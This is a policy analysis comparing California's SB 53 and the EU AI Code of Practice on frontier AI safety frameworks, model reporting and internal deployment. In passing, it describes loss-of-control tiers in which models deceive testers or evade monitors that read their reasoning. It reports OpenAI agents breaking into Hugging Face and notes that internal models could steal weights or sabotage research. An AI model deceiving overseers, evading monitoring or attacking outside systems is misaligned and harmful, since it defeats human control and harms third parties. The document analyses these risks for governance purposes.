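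The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

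### From Article 55 to the Code's framework

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and secure their models, but does not mention a framework. The details come from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code. Signatories commit to a framework that is "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice.

The deadline for the framework can fall long before a model is finished. A signatory must give the framework final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Sorrel, the invented company, has too little revenue to need a framework in California. If it had signed the safety chapter and notified the Commission on the day it began training model D, it would have needed an approved framework by day 28 of a 217-day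 training run. It would then have had to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

**Identifying risks.** Signatories must assess every systemic-risk model for four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

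Under the Code, developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The Code's definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for human criminals, which SB 53 arguably does not cover.

**Setting tiers and acceptance criteria.** For each named risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. In the framework, it must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. The company must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case, for instance, its tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. That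 can mean restricting or recalling a model already on the market.

**Safety and security measures.** The Code is fairly flexible about safety measures. They must withstand attempts to defeat them, and examples include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and giving vetted users access first. The Code is more specific about security. A signatory must plan to withstand hostile insiders and, at a minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every copy, and checking at least every six months who has access. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download.

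**Assigning responsibility.** The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes sufficient for most companies. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks and must not also run research or products. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the system is adequate. The separation matters because an executive whose job is to ship a model has a reason to find its risks acceptable.

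**Updating the framework.** A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed. The assessment must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. SB 53 requires a yearly review but not this record. Signatories must also include a changelog with each update, explaining how and why the text changed.

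### How much each law fixes

| Question | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks must the company cover? | Three kinds of catastrophic incident | Four named risks, plus any other systemic risks it identifies |
| Who sets the danger thresholds? | The developer, in whatever form it chooses | The company, but they must be measurable and based on capabilities |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Only if the framework says so | Yes, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator |
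| What happens if the risk is too high? | Whatever the framework says | The company may not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Who reads the framework? | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where that is needed to assess or reduce risk |

The Code is more demanding, but it also leaves the most important judgement to the company. A signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster. A company that sets its risk tiers too high could follow every step and still release a dangerous model, though the AI Office would have the full framework and could challenge the justification. One advantage of California's approach is that independent researchers can read the framework itself, apart from redactions, rather than only a summary.

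One document can serve both laws. METR (2025) published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its California framework and as the public summary of its EU one.

### Who signed the safety chapter

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter does not yet require anything of signatories without a systemic-risk model, which probably includes many of the 21. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

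Meta is the most prominent company that did not sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

A provider that has not signed the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", or comply with a European harmonised standard once one exists. Meta therefore doesn't need a board risk committee or tiers in the Code's format, but it must convince the Commission that its own methods of testing, mitigation and security are adequate, a term Article 55 does not define. The Commission will probably judge these methods against the Code, so Meta may have to explain each difference. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that providers that don't sign lose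 legal certainty.

### Loss of control in the published frameworks

Anthropic published its California framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Other companies' frameworks show that developers can treat the same risk differently. Loss of control is a good risk to compare across frameworks because both laws cover it and nobody has an established way to measure it.

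OpenAI describes three tiers. A first-tier model can complete complex tasks and behaves deceptively only in narrow situations that testers set up. A second-tier model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. It uses "holistic judgment", based on test results and other evidence, to decide whether a model has reached a tier.

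xAI started with a number. In its framework of December 2025, it would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Anyone able to run the benchmark could check that. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, so the threshold was precise without being strict. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk with a margin of security, according to Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change. The new wording closely resembles the Code's, and it gives an outsider nothing to measure.

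Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for a related danger, AI that speeds up AI research. An early version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration. The next version, published before SB 53 took effect, dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates".

OpenAI's published document has no tiers for manipulation. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It may be right, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four named risks. The published document is a summary, so OpenAI may have included manipulation tiers in the full version for the AI Office.

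The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. California could still push for more detail. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53.

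### How a company can lower its own standard

Suppose Larch, the invented company with three models, has promised in its California framework to have an outside laboratory test its safeguards before it releases any model that can help build a biological weapon. Tests show that model C, used only inside the company, has this ability. The laboratory needs three months. On 1 March Larch changes the promise to "an appropriate review", which its own staff do. It releases C the next day, and on 31 March publishes the new framework with the justification that outside testing took too long.

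The Attorney General could argue that the old version still applied on 2 March, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework. Larch could avoid that argument by publishing the new version a day before releasing C. SB 53 does not require anyone to approve the change and sets no standard for the justification.

Larch would find this harder in the EU if it had signed the safety chapter. The Code requires outside evaluation, subject to the two exceptions in the table, so Larch could not remove that requirement by editing its framework. The revised framework would also have to remain state-of-the-art. Larch might still redraw its tiers so that C fell into a lower one, then try to persuade the AI Office that the new tiers were reasonable.

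Meta and Microsoft have both loosened their commitments. Meta used to rule out releasing a model that it rated as high-risk, and now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, a change it attributed to aligning with regulatory obligations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes regulation and company practice as evolving together. Microsoft's change is an example of how that can weaken a commitment, because the company seems to have relaxed a stricter voluntary practice to match the legal minimum.

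Zhu's study compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, some from before SB 53 took effect and some from after. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the classification and Zhu was the only human to check it. Two other models classified a sample and also found that most changes went in that direction.

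A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the legal document. When Anthropic published its California framework, it kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a commitment to pause training under certain conditions even if competitors carried on. The new version commits the company to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead. Because the commitment was in the voluntary policy, changing it did not by itself trigger SB 53's 30-day rule. OpenAI also has a voluntary Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to what either company says about managing catastrophic risk, including in its voluntary policy.

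### Whether publicity makes weakening costly

Anthropic responds to this worry by saying that SB 53 prevents companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. If a company has to publish and defend a weaker framework, journalists, employees, customers and legislators can object to it. Some weakening does attract criticism. For example, the Future of Life Institute publicly urged Anthropic to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. A company can also correct a rule that turned out to be useless more easily under a disclosure requirement than under a fixed legal standard.

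But critics can't object to a change they haven't noticed. Zhu checked whether readers could learn about each significant change from the company's own explanation, such as a changelog or blog post. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the company did not mention 30% of these changes. For another 34%, it named the general subject but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0.

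SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, but a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. The statute also does not require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic's California framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more basic question. Zhu counted 44 significant changes, 24 of them weakenings, and found no published explanation. SB 53 does not define a material modification, and Zhu may have missed a justification that xAI published somewhere. If there was none, it is hard to see how a revision of that size complied with the 30-day rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic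 way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The publicity argument is therefore strongest for dramatic changes, such as dropping a promise to pause, and much weaker for edits such as deleting a number or changing "will" to "may".

### The fitness of the company itself

Both framework duties cover a company's procedures, but not whether the people who own and run the company are fit to do so. EU bank supervisors, by comparison, assess whether a bank's directors are suitable, and they can oppose someone buying a large stake in the bank.

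The Code comes closest to vetting the people who control a developer in its provisions on staff and governance. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, or achieve the same protection in another way. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior management. But the company does the checks itself, to prevent theft and sabotage. If a controlling shareholder had a long record of fraud but no access to the weights, neither framework duty would be affected. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance but sets no qualifications for the people in charge.

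A framework can also leave unclear whether the people it names have the power to stop a model. OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, the legal provider of its models in the EU. Material updates to the framework also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published framework does not specify whether the Irish directors could halt a training run in the United States.

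Neither framework duty requires approval for a change of control. Suppose an investor buys Larch, replaces its board and dismisses half the safety team. If Larch's California framework never promised a particular number of staff, the dismissals would not necessarily breach it, and the new owner can rewrite the rest of the framework. A signatory of the Code would have to keep adequate resources for risk management and reassess its framework if the takeover threatened to undermine it. But the company itself would initially decide whether the takeover posed that threat, and the Code's examples of reasons for a reassessment do not include a takeover.

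The two framework duties also don't require a developer to hold reserves or plan for insolvency, though the Code does require management to oversee the allocation of enough money for managing risk. A company that is running out of cash has strong reasons to cut security and release a model early. If it fails, its model weights may be among the most valuable assets its creditors can sell. A buyer that acquired only the weights and had never trained a frontier model itself would apparently fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, so it would not need a framework for using them.

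## Notifying and reporting on each model

A company writes one framework but must file separately on each covered model. In the EU, filings begin around the start of training and continue while the model is on the market. California requires nothing about a particular model until the developer releases it, apart from summaries of risks from its internal use.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. Providers usually learn this in advance, because they estimate the size of a large training run before starting it.

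Sorrel's model D, for example, needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which take 217 days on the 20,000 chips assumed earlier. It passes 10^25 operations on about the fifteenth day. If Sorrel commits to the full run on the day training starts, it must notify the Commission by day 14, just before the model crosses the threshold. If its managers approved the run a month earlier, the notification is due before training begins.

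The notification only has to show that the model meets the condition, so it is mostly an estimate of training compute. Providers can choose their own method, and in its published FAQ the European Commission suggests working from either the model's architecture or the hardware. When providers count compute for synthetic data, they can leave out the compute used to generate any publicly accessible data, and they never have to include the compute used to train the model that generated the data. Providers submit notifications through EU SEND, the secure platform that the Commission also uses for frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports.

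The Commission has narrowed the notification duty in practice. The Act's wording could cover some models trained with under 10^25 operations, but the Commission writes that it does not expect providers to notify it of these models unless it has designated them. The provider of a small but very capable model can therefore wait for the Commission to designate it before notifying.

A notification contains little about risk, but it arrives early. If Sorrel released D two months after training ended, the AI Office would by then have known about the model for more than eight months. It could use that time to ask how Sorrel planned to test D, and the Commission encourages such informal cooperation during training. No California agency would get a comparable warning.

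### Contesting the classification

A provider must submit any arguments against classification with its notification, when it may not yet have a finished model to test. The Commission says it may consider evidence that arrives later. If the evidence is uncertain, the Commission can include conditions for reassessing the model in its decision.

Providers generally can't use a model's safeguards to show that it falls outside the class. Larch could not exclude model A on the ground that it refuses questions about biological weapons, because A would still have the underlying ability. Larch would have to show that A poses no systemic risk even without those safeguards, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models.

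A provider that contests the classification must still meet the duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. A provider with a good case may have to do much of the compliance work before the Commission decides, which makes winning less valuable.

### The public list

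Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to first publish its list of systemic-risk models, and it lets the Commission protect trade secrets when it does so. As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began, the Commission did not appear to have published a list.

The Commission also would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on a press briefing on 11 September 2026. When asked at the briefing about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman said it could restrict or recall models.

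Without a list, outsiders can't tell whether a company has failed to notify a model, successfully contested its classification, or never had to notify it at all. Outsiders have a similar problem with the training-data summaries that providers must publish for general-purpose models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL found 39 summaries in early August and judged that another 20 were missing, but it had to work out for itself which models needed one. An official list would at least settle that for systemic-risk models.

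### Technical documentation

Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including how they developed the model and how much energy it used. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories complete this documentation by the time they place the model on the market. They update it as the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's first release. Companies building on the model receive the parts meant for them. If they need more information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, they can request it and should normally receive it within 14 days.

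The AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what the Office strictly needs. Mätzler reports that in the first round of requests, in August 2026, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. A provider that had put off writing its documentation would have had to write it then, from whatever records it had kept.

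### The Model Report

The Model Report is the EU filing that covers a model's risks in detail. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must complete it before placing a systemic-risk model on the market. The company describes the model and its safeguards, gives the results of its risk assessment, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. It must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can judge the results itself.

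A company must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Office is not guaranteed any time to read it before release. The Code also lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Customers would already be using the model if the AI Office found a serious flaw during those three weeks.

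A company may cover several models in one report if it can't explain the assessment of one without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. Providers that have not signed the Code don't have to submit a Model Report, but the Commission expects them to report proactively and explain how they intend to comply.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because further training made the model more capable or a serious incident exposed a weakness. If the cause is a change that the signatory plans to release, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing it.

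The Code also requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models on the market. OpenAI lists three exceptions in its framework: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is "similarly safe or safer".

The last exception, for similarly safe models, compares the model with a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. Broadly, the model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, create materially different ways for harm to happen, or have other known features that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies still needs a Model Report, but the company can skip independent outside evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary.

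Larch's model B might qualify, since it is as capable as A. That would be sensible if Larch had assessed A properly. But if it had underestimated A's ability to help with a biological weapon, the same mistake would carry over to B, and no outside evaluator would have to look at B separately.

### California's transparency report

A transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys the model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, that means making the model available to a third party. A release to a few selected customers can therefore be enough. California's 2025 statute lists seven items that every frontier developer must publish:

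- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Sorrel could publish all seven items for D in a short paragraph. A customer would learn that D writes text and code in 30 languages, but not whether Sorrel had tested whether it could help with weapons.

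A large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail. A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the evaluator requirement by saying so.

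Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that many of them already publish with a new model to describe its tests and limitations. This avoids duplicate work, and good system cards contain much more than SB 53 requires. But a system card follows the company's own outline, so readers may have to search a long document for the four summaries. It can also be hard to tell whether an item is missing or just appears under another name, an issue in one of the complaints against OpenAI.

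### What the regulator and the public learn

| | EU notification | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Providers of systemic-risk models | Signatories of the safety chapter | All frontier developers; only large ones add risk summaries |
| Who reads it | AI Office | AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public |
| When it is due | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release |
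| What it contains | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Test results, safeguards and reasons for accepting the risks | Seven basic facts, plus four summaries from large developers |
| What the company may redact | Article 52 has no rule on redaction | Only what national security law requires | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws |

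In the EU, the regulator gets a detailed report, but the public may see very little of it, because signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, researchers, journalists and competitors get the same document on release day, and any of them can point out a mistake. But SB 53 does not require a developer that redacts a test result to send the full version to the state, so the Attorney General would have to know enough to ask for it.

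Neither report necessarily shows how a company reached its judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that safety reports depend on choices about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them.

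The criticism applies less to the Model Report, in which a company has to justify accepting the risks and describe how it decided to proceed, than to California's summaries. Suppose Larch ran a biology test for two days, saw no dangerous result and stopped, although longer testing usually brings out more ability. Larch could accurately summarise the test and its result without mentioning that it chose to stop early. Readers would need to know how long the test lasted to judge the result.

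### When a changed model needs a new filing

After releasing a model, developers usually train it further and give it new tools, and they may sell the result under a new name. The two laws treat these changes very differently.

The European Commission treats every version a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as the same model. A new version therefore does not need a new notification, whatever the provider calls it. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, because it thinks there is not yet a good way to distinguish relevant modifications from irrelevant ones.

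The rule favors the original developer. Larch pretrained A with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used half that amount to train it further. If another company had done the later training, it would have exceeded the Commission's one-third guideline and presumably become the provider of a new model. Because Larch did it, A is still the same model, even if the later training made it far more dangerous.

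It also stretches the transitional period for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission acknowledges that a new release may still benefit if it descends from one of those models. Suppose a company first sold a model in July 2025 and released a far more capable version in November 2026 after extensive reinforcement learning. On the Commission's reading, the company could wait until August 2027 to comply for both. Outsiders may be unable to check whether the new version descends from the old one, because they would need unpublished details of its training.

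California would probably require a report on that version if it had taken more than 10^26 operations, since SB 53 covers "substantially modified" models. But the statute doesn't define the term. A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need new disclosures. Smaller frontier developers such as Sorrel don't need a framework, so they don't have to state how they decide.

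OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no explicit test for a substantial modification. It has rules for updating the EU Model Report and mentions lighter evaluations that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model. A reader might guess that OpenAI would apply something similar in California, but that falls short of the description the statute calls for and would help little in predicting whether a particular update would get a report.

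### A model that improves a little every month

Suppose Larch releases A in January with a score of 40% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Larch then updates A every month, and each update raises the score by three percentage points. After twelve updates, A scores 76%.

Larch could define a substantial modification in its California framework as a gain of more than five points over the previous version. No single update would qualify, so Larch would publish no new reports, and its January report would remain the latest even after the model's score had nearly doubled. Larch could instead measure the gain from the version covered by its last report. Every second update would then exceed five points, and Larch would publish six new reports in the year. SB 53 requires Larch to describe its method but does not specify which one to use.

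The Attorney General could argue that a model scoring 76% is a substantially modified version of one that scored 40%, regardless of how Larch's framework defines the term, because the duty to publish doesn't refer to the developer's own definition. Larch would reply that the Legislature told developers to decide when a modification is substantial, and that it followed its published method. A court could reasonably agree with either side. The ban on misleading statements might help the Attorney General if Larch kept promoting the January results as current, but it is less clear that an old report becomes misleading just because Larch leaves it online.

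The EU would not require a new notification for any of the twelve versions. The Model Report is better suited to gradual change, because Larch has to check whether its existing justification still holds. If that justification relied on A scoring below 50%, the fourth update, at 52%, would undermine it, and Larch would have to complete a new assessment before releasing that version.

If the justification was vaguer, the six-monthly update would still be due in July, when A scored 58%, as long as A was among Larch's most capable models on the market. Once Larch released a more capable model, that deadline would no longer apply to A, and Larch would have to notice for itself that the original justification no longer held. But the European Commission requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, training compute or other measures. A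 company that checked monthly would easily catch this kind of drift.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework and the other steps it took to follow it, so the report's contents depend on the framework. A gap in the report can mean that the developer skipped a step, took it without reporting it, or never promised it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and both disputes depend on what OpenAI had promised in its documents.

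The first was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

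OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

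The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

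Whether OpenAI complied depends on what its framework meant before the release. If the framework required both conditions, OpenAI complied as long as its finding on autonomy was sound. If high cyber capability was enough, OpenAI broke its own rule, and explaining this in the model's safety report would be a poor substitute for amending the framework and justifying the change. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't obviously help, because it applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework.

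The finding on autonomy is also open to question. In its later Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. The same caution about autonomy would have been a reason to apply the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The complaint over GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In September the Midas Project alleged that the company had since broken SB 53 at least three times, with its releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not assign any of these models to a risk tier in the framework. Their system cards had no sections corresponding to the framework's four risk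 categories.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to serious risks and said the governance framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

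The governance framework does not clearly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model. OpenAI writes there that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it considerable discretion. It has not defined tiers for manipulation, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. An allegation based only on the missing numbers would therefore be fairly weak.

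For cyber offence, the gap may be mostly in labelling. The governance framework's third tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in hardened systems without human help. A model that OpenAI rates "critical" because it can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own would probably belong in that tier, so readers of the Astra system card learned the main point even though the card didn't state the tier.

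The omission of loss of control is harder to explain. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it currently estimates this risk's severity and probability. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so a report based on that document would leave it out. If OpenAI assessed the risk under its governance framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it made no assessment, it seems to have departed from the governance framework. OpenAI's best answer would be that other tests in the system cards covered the same risk under different names, but it would need to show which ones.

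OpenAI may also have recorded tiers in the Model Reports it must send the AI Office as a signatory of the Code. In the governance framework, it treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document and says it also publishes details in system cards. But SB 53 requires the summaries to be public, so a loss-of-control assessment that only the AI Office could read would support OpenAI's case to that office without meeting the California duty.

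### The official response

As of early December 2026, no authority had publicly ruled on either complaint. After the first complaint, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The lack of a public ruling therefore doesn't show that the office rejected the allegations.

The office did subpoena OpenAI in late September, though mainly over a different matter, as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), mentions a formal investigation of the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said his team was "looking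 very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The introduction accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper oversight and misleading the public about its safeguards, but it does not mention the missing risk tiers or the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

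## Covering models used inside the company

Most duties on individual models start at or around release, but the developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model and may work with it for months before any customer can.

### Why release can come too late

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026. The company announced it six weeks later and gave it only to selected cybersecurity partners. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in May 2026, cites a METR estimate that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

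Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 show how far internal models can be ahead of released ones. 机器之心 reports that three unreleased models, from August, September and November, scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's index of many benchmarks. Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on the market, scored 179.4, so the September model was still ahead of every Claude model customers could use in early December. The November model, which Kaplan confirmed is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally, was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, more than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

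Anthropic did not disclose how much computation it used to train these three models. If the November model took less than 10^26 operations, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did, SB 53's rules on internal use do not cover it.

Staff can also use a model in riskier ways than customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. A misbehaving model, or an employee misusing one, could steal model weights or sabotage the next model. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents, some running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face in July.

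Release has advantages as a trigger for legal duties. It is a public event with a date, and it gives the model to people the developer hasn't vetted. Internal use tends to begin gradually, as a few researchers try an early version, more colleagues start using it, and eventually the company depends on it. Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no single moment when such a model counts as deployed. A law on internal use therefore has to define a starting point that the developer can identify and a regulator can check.

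### What the EU AI Act excludes

The EU AI Act has three exclusions for research and development:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development activity before a model or system goes on the market or into service.
- **Article 3(63)** defines a general-purpose AI model so as to leave out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

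None of these mentions a finished model that a company uses in its own business and never sells. Whether the Act covers such a model depends mainly on what counts as placing it on the market. Article 3 defines this as first making the model available on the EU market, which includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.

The Act can also cover an AI system, which combines one or more models with other software, when a company puts it "into service", for instance by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act applies to, does not mention putting a general-purpose *model* into service, and much of the dispute comes from that omission.

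Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, supports arguments both for and against covering models used inside the company. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. But it exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

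### The argument that the Act covers internal models

Pistillo's main argument for coverage has four steps:

1. To get useful work out of a model, a company connects it to tools, code and other software, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the company lets its staff in the EU use that system, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
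4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

Kwon and Casper make the same argument from recital 97 and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues for covering internal systems but concedes some uncertainty about general-purpose models.

Pistillo considers another argument for covering internal use less persuasive. A company that uses a model in its own business arguably supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", and the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

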